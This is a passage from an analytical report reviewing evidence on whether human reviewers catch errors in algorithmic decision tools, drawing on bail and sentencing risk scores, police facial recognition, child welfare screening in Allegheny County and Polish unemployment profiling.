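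Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences and followed the generic model more when it agreed with them. Their results only partly support this, because participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair model, the generic model or no model. Participants who could override a model could therefore still act on existing prejudice, but access to a model did not make them more prejudiced.

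The researchers also interviewed 13 professionals from the experiment who volunteered. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer advice on when to override a recommendation and said they seldom learned whether decisions had turned out well. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses the biases of both people and AI. That makes sense for this kind of error, since a single choice of a man over a woman rarely proves bias.

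Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran an earlier set of experiments in the Netherlands concerning public officials. Participants saw a prediction that a teacher would perform badly or well, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

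In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background and found what they called selective adherence. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran this last experiment soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate families receiving childcare benefits, and they suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias.

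The absence of automation bias in these experiments does not show that officials catch an algorithm's mistakes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, so officials who accepted bad advice as readily from one as from the other would show no automation bias.

### When people improve on the system

The best single explanation for these mixed results comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person received the AI's input and made the final decision, as a bail judge does.

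The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger in tasks where participants chose between fixed options, such as granting or refusing (*g* = −0.27).

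When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made its decisions worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

An earlier study illustrates this. It used the same type of participants, the same interface and equally accurate AI on different tasks. When the task was to recognise fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but people with the AI's help were right only 69% of the time. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

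In the bird task, people clearly caught the system's mistakes. The AI got 27 of every 100 pictures wrong, and participants' final answers were right on 17 more pictures than the AI's. So they corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63%, and more if they also changed some right answers to wrong ones. They could recognise a bird, which was the difference between them and the people judging hotel reviews, who had the same sort of screen and advice of the same average quality.

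Newer evidence on generative AI, which includes the language models that officials might use to summarise a file or draft a decision, does not suggest that the losses have ended. Earlier evidence had suggested that they might have. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise capable AI systems, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction in the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

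Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find newer experiments and extract their results. As of October 2026, their analysis shares almost no studies with the earlier one.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, against people alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
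| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |

The last figure for 2026 rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments with generative AI never tested the AI alone. This is a serious gap for oversight, because an experiment that only compares officials with and without a language model can show that the model helps the official, but not whether the official improves on the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that their agents may have missed studies or misread them. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

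Both analyses cover many kinds of work and include gains in speed and creativity along with accuracy. They started from reviews in fields such as education, software engineering and clinical medicine, and results varied widely between experiments. A benefit office would therefore be taking a risk if it applied the averages directly.

Reviewing a language model's work may also be harder than reviewing a risk score. A caseworker who disagrees with a score can go back to the facts in the file. But if the caseworker has read only a language model's summary of the file, and the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, they have no sign that anything is missing. They can catch the omission only by reading the file themselves, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

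If relative skill matters as much as the 2024 analysis suggests, reviewers with the same information as the model will improve on its output in fewer tasks as models get better. This is Bainbridge's argument, with quantitative evidence added. An agency would then have less reason to rely on case-by-case review for accuracy as its software improves, unless its officials know things the software doesn't. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that such comparisons do not establish causes.

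### How far laboratory results carry over

These experiments bear little resemblance to most officials' jobs. The legal scholar Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, criticises researchers for trying to draw general conclusions from "highly stylised experiments and simulations". In his view, what an overseer does depends on how an organisation arranges the work and on the role the law assigns, such as final decision-maker or system operator. He does not dispute the direction of the evidence, however, and describes the empirical studies as consistently finding that human oversight does not improve a system's performance.

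The most important difference is probably the information reviewers have. Green and Chen gave participants the same five facts about each defendant that the software used, plus race and gender. Participants had almost nothing to correct the score with, so most of their departures from it were bound to be noise. A judge can learn from the defence lawyer that the defendant missed court last time because he was in another county's jail, and a caseworker can telephone the claimant. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about reviewers who have relevant information that the software lacks. It does apply to a caseworker who sees only the software's inputs.

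Predictions are also easier to grade than judgments. One research question in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) was how predictions of re-arrest differ from judges' decisions to incarcerate. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may fully agree with the score but think the charge is too minor to justify jail. Counting that release as a wrongful override would be a mistake, and an experiment that collects only probability estimates cannot distinguish it from a bad prediction.

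Other differences suggest that laboratory experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. Participants in Green and Chen's first experiment worked for 20 minutes on average, judged few cases, and earned money for every accurate answer. Officials may work with the same system for years, under pressure to clear a queue, and Spatola expects vigilance to decline in those conditions. Real stakes don't necessarily prevent this decline. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a field study of small business lending, examined the effects of judging loan officers on both the quantity and the quality of the loans they approve. This made better use of what officers knew beyond the recorded data and limited the harm from conflicts of interest, but it worsened the effects of algorithm aversion and mental fatigue.

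Whether training and experience close the gap is less clear. In the 2024 pooled analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference to whether people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In the 2026 analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments like Green and Chen's may understate how much a score would help a judge. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were experienced, but they were not trained for its task, which was to guess how many sums someone could do from that person's age and income. They also questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the recommendations.

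The best supported of these findings is that people don't make full use of good advice. It appears among online workers, among bank and personnel staff, and in pooled results for both older and generative AI. Green and Chen found that laypeople cannot tell how accurate a score is. There is little reason to expect bail judges to do much better, since they never find out what most of the people they detain would have done if released.

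The evidence that officials simply obey the computer is weaker. Radiologists followed bad advice disastrously often, while personnel staff largely ignored advice that would have earned them money, and Dutch civil servants deferred no more to an algorithm than to an expert. A legislature cannot tell in advance which of these groups its caseworkers will resemble. It also cannot assume that the exact figures will carry over, such as the score moving estimates by 68% for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. Green and Chen say further research is needed to find out whether judges behave the same way.

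Relative skill is easier for an agency to check itself. It can give its officials old cases with known outcomes and all the information they would normally have, hide the software's output, and compare their decisions with the software's. If the officials' pooled results are clearly worse, the agency has good reason to doubt that their review will improve the software's accuracy. For bail, a court could run this test only on defendants whom judges had released, who may differ from those they jailed.

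## Oversight in criminal justice

American judges have full authority to depart from risk scores, and they often do. Courts record which released defendants miss a hearing or face a new arrest, so researchers can measure how well judges use this authority in real cases.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial score from Arnold Ventures. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that its developers used 750,000 records to estimate how strongly facts about a defendant are associated with misconduct before trial. They turned the results into whole-number weights for the defendant's age and eight details of criminal history, but not race or gender. The points are added up to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new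 arrest, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime.

Each jurisdiction then uses its own formula to turn these scores into a recommendation, such as release without payment or cash bail. As Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score*, the scores work the same way everywhere, but the formula reflects local circumstances and values. Two counties can therefore give identical defendants the same risk scores but opposite recommendations, because they differ on how much risk justifies bail.

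*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes another tool, which a large mid-Atlantic city developed for itself. It gave each defendant up to 30 points for the risk of a new arrest and sorted the totals into six bands. Judges saw the band and the facts behind it, but not the total. The tool recommended detention for defendants in the top band, about 16% of cases.

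The judge's report also included information that the score left out, such as the details of the charges, the defendant's address and any special concerns of the officer who prepared it. Judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing, which was by video and usually lasted less than five minutes.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Court records show which released defendants missed court or were rearrested, but not which detained defendants would have done neither if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

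Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. The judge releases 80 of them, and 12 of those (15%) miss court or reoffend. The rate for the other 20, had they been released, could be different, because the judge may have detained them for a reason the score doesn't include, such as a threat against a witness. Their rate would be higher than 15% if the judge read such signs well, and might be lower if the judge read them badly.

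Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated letting an algorithm choose which defendants to detain. They estimated that crime could fall by up to 24% without increasing the jail population, as Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. The algorithm replaced the judge, so the simulation does not show what happens when a judge oversees the algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that such studies overstate judges' mistakes, since judges may knowingly be lenient with high-risk young defendants.

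A randomised trial can get around the missing outcomes. Let *q* be the share of all defendants who would behave well if released, *g* the share whom the judge releases and who behave well, and *b* the share whom the judge releases and who do not. The judge's wrong releases are *b* and the wrong detentions are *q* − *g*, so the total share of errors is

*q* − *g* + *b*

Nobody knows *q*. But if judges see the score in a randomly chosen set of cases, *q* should be about the same in the cases with and without the score, so it cancels out when researchers compare the two groups. For example, suppose judges release 750 of 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the score, 600 of those released behave well and 150 do not. With the score, 620 behave well and 130 do not. The judges with the score made 20 fewer wrong releases and 20 fewer wrong detentions, even though the total number of wrong detentions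 is still unknown.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues relied on the city's shift system, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, in place of a randomised trial. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their records roughly show how all such defendants behave when released. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct that would follow if the algorithm alone decided and released everyone up to a given score.

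They then compared each judge with an algorithm releasing the same share of defendants, which separates skill from leniency. A judge who releases more people than the tool's designers intended, but ranks defendants in the same order as the tool, will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that release rate. A judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently.

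The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. For about 90% of the judges, the misconduct rate among released defendants was higher than it would have been under the algorithm's decisions, and for 69% it was higher than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, the judges' overrides raised this rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

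The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain other defendants with low scores, but misconduct did not fall.

Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% offended or missed court. The researchers estimate that this rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. The total number who offended or missed court would still have risen, from about 13 to about 15 in every 100 defendants, because the judges had released only 83% of them.

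The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm, and they tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct more equally than the algorithm did. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and the defendants involved looked similar on the factors in the score. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the score leaves out. In a survey, they attached more importance than the weaker judges did to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and far less to demographic factors such as race. This fits the laboratory finding that people can improve on software when they have information it lacks.

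This measure would understate the skill of judges with goals other than preventing misconduct, but the law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. When the researchers repeated the analysis separately by race, age, education and severity of the charge, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm in every group. Counting only new violent crime gave similar results to the main analysis.

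Public scrutiny doesn't seem to improve judges' oversight of algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. They soon returned to their usual practice, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. The election seems to have made these judges follow the software more, at least when it recommended detention, although having to answer for a decision reduces automation bias in some experiments.

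### One score in Wisconsin and Utah

Researchers have tested the PSA itself in randomised trials. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received the PSA report in about half of the cases. Imai and colleagues later analysed a similar trial in four Utah counties. In both trials, the researchers knew what the recommendation would have been in cases where the judge did not see it.

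| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Setting | Court hearing | Paper file, no hearing |
| Release recommended, judge set cash bail: without the report | 9.4% of cases | 52.7% of cases |
| The same, with the report | 7.4% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended, judge released: without the report | 20.7% | 5.0% |
| The same, with the report | 17.1% | 5.6% |

The table classifies every decision as either release without payment or cash bail. A defendant given cash bail can still go home after paying it, and a defendant the judge releases may stay in jail for another reason, such as an immigration case.

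Seeing the report moved judges somewhat closer to the recommendation in both places, but when they departed from it, Dane County's judges were mostly more lenient and Utah's were mostly far harsher. Utah's judges set cash bail in about 72% of the cases where the recommendation was release, even when they had seen the report. A law that encouraged judges to override the PSA more often might therefore lead them to release more people in Wisconsin and jail more in Utah.

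In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the report did not make judges' decisions significantly more accurate. Automatically following the recommendation would have led to significantly more errors than the judges made about who would miss court and who would commit a violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. A large language model also made worse decisions than the judge.

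The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. The Dane County study compared judges with the tool's unadjusted recommendations, which came from a local formula that was stricter than the judges. Some of the tool's errors may therefore come from the county's choice of threshold rather than from a poor ranking of defendants. A more lenient formula might have done better with the same scores.

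The judges in Wisconsin may also have had better information than Utah's. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that they had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and that the defence lawyer sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. Utah's judges had a similar police account but decided without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer.

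Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on how one weighs the harms. Imai and colleagues tried a range of weights, including for the harm of cash bail itself and for the regret a judge might feel about imposing it on someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. The more weight they gave to the harm of bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the report, because it made them more lenient.

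They also point out that a risk score predicts only what will happen if the court releases someone without bail, not whether bail would help. Of three high-risk defendants with the same score, one might stay out of trouble because of bail, another might reoffend either way, and a third might reoffend only because of it. An override that distinguishes between them could be right even if the score is perfectly accurate.

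### When judges follow a recommendation

A recommendation can influence a judge even when it adds no information. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, whose risk levels the judges could already see. Decisions without money bail then rose by about half for these defendants. Some of the rise came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased decisions without money bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

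Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the state's recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. A recommendation can therefore change decisions without making anyone better at spotting errors.

Kentucky's judges still departed from the default recommendation far more often than reformers had hoped. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge overruled it about two-thirds of the time. The release rate rose by only 4 percentage points, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37.

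The benefits were also unequal. An earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) analysed about 142,000 Kentucky cases by race. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants with the same risk scores. Before the change, the two groups had received similar treatment at these risk levels.

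Most of the gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A review of one judge's overrides might therefore find no unequal treatment, even though discretion had widened the gap across the state. The 2025 version of the paper leaves out this analysis of race.

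In Virginia, courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just on either side of the cut-off for being recommended an alternative to jail or prison. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of all the people recommended for an alternative received one.

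Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that risk scores reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), they detected neither a gain in public safety nor a fall in incarceration.

One reason was that judges used their discretion to treat young defendants more leniently. Age is a strong predictor of reoffending, so young defendants tend to have high scores. Full compliance with the recommendations would have raised their chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual rise was 4 points. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. Weighing such considerations is part of a judge's job at sentencing, although the law ruled them out for bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city.

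Some judges hardly use the score at all. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing tool, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". Human oversight there was real, but the tool had little effect on decisions for judges to correct. A review of the research, *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

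### *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores from a tool called COMPAS in sentencing because judges keep their discretion over each sentence. Indiana's Supreme Court had also relied on judges' discretion in a similar ruling in 2010. COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. Unlike the PSA, which uses nine facts and simple points, COMPAS has hundreds of inputs, and outsiders cannot see how it combines them. The Wisconsin court required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany the score.

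Under the Wisconsin ruling, a score may inform some aspects of a sentence but not determine them. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. Green objects that this reasoning is circular. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may support only a sentence the judge would have given anyway.

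Green also thinks the court gave judges conflicting advice. It praised risk scores as reliable while warning that they could be inaccurate and biased, and it left each judge to work out what to do. He thinks the court should have examined the tool's quality and decided whether a score ought to affect a sentence at all. If it was not satisfied on both points, it should have kept the scores from judges.

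The court has a reasonable answer to the charge of circularity. Appeal courts often uphold a decision because an alleged error made no difference to the result. The remark about Loomis's sentence may have been a reason for upholding that one sentence, rather than a condition for every future use of a score. And a rule that a score must not determine a sentence may mean only that a score, like much other evidence, is not enough by itself. For example, testimony that a car like the defendant's was near the scene could not justify a conviction alone, but it could decide the case when combined with other evidence of guilt.

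On this reading, a score can change some sentences as long as the judge has other reasons that support the result. The defendant can then challenge those reasons on appeal. The court's defenders could add that judges predicted reoffending long before they had software, and that without the score they would have to do so by intuition.

This defence removes the contradiction, but it requires judges to know how much a score has influenced them. The simulated sentencing experiments Green cites suggest that they often don't. The results from Virginia raise a similar doubt. People just above and just below the cut-off were nearly alike, yet about six in every 100 were locked up or spared because of the side they fell on. The recommendation decided those cases even though the judges had full discretion and could probably have given other reasons for either sentence. An appeal court looking at a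 single case cannot tell whether the recommendation decided it.

The list of concerns is unlikely to solve this problem, since a similar warning made little difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

### Police and facial recognition

Judges often override scores when they shouldn't, but some police officers have accepted facial recognition matches they should have rejected. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted people. When the software reports a match, an officer decides whether it is credible enough to act on. Green cites Fussey and Murray's (2020) study of its use in London, which found that officers "overwhelmingly overestimated the credibility" of the system and judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

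Suppose that 20 of every 100 matches are correct and officers accept 60. Even if those 60 include all the correct matches, the other 40 are the wrong people. But the officers have also rejected 40 false matches, so their review has raised the share of correct decisions from 20% to 60%. They would pass a test that measured only whether human involvement improved on the software, even though two-thirds of the people they stopped had been wrongly matched to someone on the list.

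In Detroit, police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that, according to Green, was clearly wrong. It was the first known arrest of this kind in the United States. The three companies that produced the system blamed the police for not following a proper investigation process. Detroit's police chief also blamed "sloppy" investigative work rather than the software, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

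The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, an officer who rejected every match without looking would be right in 96 of 100 cases. Green argues that the main responsibility lies with the companies and the police leaders who chose to use such a system, especially in a city with a large Black population when the technology was known to be less accurate on Black faces. He thinks no form of human oversight could make police use of facial recognition acceptable, and he supports banning it.

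The chief's argument still deserves consideration, because a poor tool can sometimes produce useful leads. If police treat a match only as a reason to investigate someone, they can check where that person was at the time of the crime before making an arrest. This gives them evidence the software did not have, whereas comparing the same two photographs again would not. But the argument works only if officers always make these checks, and in the Detroit case they didn't. Even reliable checks would not answer all of Green's objections. According to the department's own data, it used the system almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects, so the burden of false leads would still fall on them.

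### Who can use the authority well

One response to the bail findings is to allow overrides only by judges who are good at them. That skill seems to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between estimated performance in the two halves, after adjusting for statistical noise.

Finding the skilled judges is harder. Experience, a law degree, political affiliation and the frequency of overrides did not reliably predict performance. Only a background in law enforcement did, and judges who had one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Although the judges in the study averaged about 600 cases each, the estimates were generally too imprecise to grade a single judge reliably. The share of judges who beat the algorithm is also uncertain. Its standard error is about 6 percentage points,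 so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to a fifth.

A court could instead stop all judges from overriding the algorithm. The researchers estimate that doing this in the mid-Atlantic city, with the same release rate, would have prevented about 300 incidents of misconduct a year. But the best judges could then no longer act on what they knew, and a defendant with a good objection to the score would have no judge who could act on it. In Virginia, letting the algorithm decide sentences would also have sent more young people to prison.

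There are good reasons to let judges depart from a score even where most of them make predictions worse by doing so, but those reasons do not show that judges will catch the software's errors. A legislature that wants to rely on judges to catch errors needs evidence from the court in question, since judges given the same PSA scores were more lenient than the tool in Wisconsin and harsher in Utah. For facial recognition, the legislature can also require police to find independent evidence before an arrest. A bail judge cannot check a prediction this way because the predicted event has not happened yet.

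## Oversight in welfare and social services

Many welfare decisions, unlike bail decisions, depend on facts that already exist, such as a claimant's earnings last month. An official who doubts the software can ask for a payslip, so oversight should be easier in a benefit office than in a bail court. Whether it has worked has depended on what officials could look up, how much time they had and, in the worst cases, whether any official reviewed the case.

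### What officials can check, and who pays for the delay

An eligibility check establishes whether a person meets the conditions for a payment. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, for example, pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults with a monthly income below R624. Documents or a phone call can usually settle whether someone qualifies.

A fraud flag means only that the software rates a claim as more likely than others to be false, so an official who clears an honest claimant has not necessarily found a fault in the software. The claimant's main concern is how much harm the investigation does.

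In a needs assessment, an agency decides what help a person should get, or whether a family needs attention. It can't settle this from documents alone, because it has to predict what will happen to people and judge who should come first when money or staff are short.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, draw a related distinction between diagnostic tasks, where people could in principle establish the truth, and prognostic tasks, which concern the future. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks and algorithm aversion mostly in prognostic ones. If this pattern holds in welfare, officials will tend to follow an income check too readily and a needs score too rarely.

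While an error awaits review, the claimant bears most of the cost. Suppose software wrongly stops a payment of £400 a month and an official restores it after three months. The agency has kept £1,200 it owed, and the claimant may have borrowed to pay the rent. If the software wrongly approves the same payment, the claimant has the money while the agency investigates, and the agency can usually demand it back. The claimant also has to start most reviews, by finding documents and meeting a deadline, so a wrongful refusal costs the agency nothing if nobody challenges it.

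An agency could take on more of this cost by continuing to pay benefits until an official has reviewed the decision to stop them. It would lose some money to people who were not entitled to it and could not repay. Provisional payments on new claims would carry the same risk, probably on a larger scale.

### Call screeners who corrected wrong scores

The best evidence that welfare staff can catch a system's mistakes comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, which surrounds Pittsburgh. In August 2016, the county gave its child protection hotline staff a risk score to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county later discovered and disclosed that the fault had produced some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues used it to test whether staff had followed those scores.

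The score comes from two models that use records of a family's past contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health services. One model estimates the probability that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and the other estimates the probability that someone will report the child again. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the report. If any child scores 18 or more for placement, the software labels the report a "mandatory" investigation. Staff can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves.

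The fault sometimes made database queries return zeros for families that had a history. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. The researchers recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared both sets with the staff's decisions. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports in which staff had a real choice.

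Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they had the score, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could. But they changed which reports they chose to investigate.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct placement score of 18 or more, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct placement score of 18 or more, with the tool | 71% |
| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
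| Reports labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11–15 | About 30% |

Staff were good at recognising scores that were too low. In the middle range of scores, they investigated underestimated reports about twice as often as other reports with similar displayed scores. The county then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they investigated, compared with 15% of the others. Staff investigated roughly the same share of the reports that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

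They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated most of the families mistakenly labeled mandatory, and below the top range of scores it was much less clear that they treated inflated scores differently from correct ones. A database error could therefore still lead to an investigation of a family that should have been left alone.

The figures look worse if one treats every correct mandatory label as the right decision. Staff overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. If *x* is the share of labels that were mistaken, good overrides make up 0.43*x* of all labelled reports and bad ones 0.34 − 0.43*x*. Good overrides therefore outnumber bad ones only if *x* is above about 40%. The true share was probably much lower, since most scores were right or nearly right.

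But a correct score does not settle whether to investigate, because staff also have to consider what the caller told them, whether anyone has recently investigated the family, and how many investigators are available. The county did not expect them to follow the score every time. The study therefore gives good evidence that staff could distinguish some wrong scores from right ones, but it does not show that their overrides improved decisions overall. Even the correct score is only a model's estimate, and the county's decision to open a case after an investigation also reflected a social worker's judgement.

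De-Arteaga and colleagues identify several working conditions that probably helped, although they could not test them separately. Staff had the details of the call and could look up the county's records themselves, which still contained the histories that the software had read as zeros. Staff also had time to examine this information, and they had learned to screen calls before the score existed. The county could lose this last advantage through staff turnover, because new staff would never have worked without a score.

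The display may also have mattered, because it gave staff the score but none of the facts behind it. If staff had seen those facts, they might have noticed the wrong zeros. But they might also have trusted the summary, stopped consulting the original records, and so missed more errors.

Staff apparently corrected individual decisions without discovering the fault that made the scores wrong. They could respond to a worrying call despite a low score and still not know that the software was misreading hundreds of other families' records. Finding the fault required comparing scores with records across many cases. The researchers used the same kind of comparison to check for unequal treatment, and found no sign that staff followed the score more readily for Black children or in poorer neighbourhoods.

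Other child welfare agencies may not have these conditions. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes caseworkers who had to do extra "repair work" when algorithms disrupted their agency's procedures, although they were already short of time and resources. It also describes a simple tool, designed around caseworkers' own decisions, that led to better outcomes after the agency invested heavily in supporting its use. Kawakami et al. (2022) interviewed and observed staff who used a child welfare algorithm. They note that almost no earlier research had examined workers' experience of such systems, so it is hard to say how typical Allegheny's screeners are.

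### Clerks without the time or security to disagree

Clerks in Poland's job centres could also overrule their profiling software, but they almost never did. From 2014, the software sorted each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, it scored 24 pieces of information from 0 to 8, such as age, gender, disability and time out of work. Some of this information came from an interview with questions that sounded open but had fixed answers. When clerks asked what was keeping someone out of work, they had to choose one of 22 options.

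About 2% of unemployed people got the first profile, for those likely to find work quickly, and 65% got the second, which offered the most help. The other 33% got the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness, disability or addiction. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that this group was formally excluded from most employment programmes.

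The software let clerks accept or reject each profile. Early statistics indicated that they rejected just under 1 in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most clerks lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

A rate this low would be reasonable if the software were nearly perfect, but Poland's was probably far from perfect. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change the system. Officials with such a low opinion of the tool probably disagreed with more than a few of its results. The country's Supreme Audit Office also found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up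 in the third profile.

Niklas found that for many clerks the computer made the decision, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. If they did this by choosing different answers during the interview, the software would have produced the desired profile and the statistics would have recorded no override.

The clerks deferred to the software more because of their workload and fear of blame than because of their beliefs about it. Algorithm aversion should have been a greater danger than deference, because the software was predicting how hard people would find it to get work. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that earlier research on oversight concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their circumstances. It identifies four kinds of factors that shaped the clerks'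 oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

The first remedy for this failure is to give clerks more time and protect them when they disagree for good reasons. That could have corrected some wrong profiles, but it would not have changed the discriminatory scoring rules or given job centres more help to offer people with the third profile.

Unemployed people had no right to learn how the software had assessed them, challenge its decision or demand that a person intervene. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained the interview questions and scoring rules through freedom of information law, partly by going to court. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system because parliament, not the government, should have specified which data it used. The ruling did not depend on whether the clerks' oversight worked. The government then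 decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### Debts that no official checked

In Australia, the government took officials out of most of the process. Between 2015 and 2019, its benefits agency ran a debt recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. Software compared the income people reported while claiming benefits with the income their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures did not match, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, often from several years earlier.

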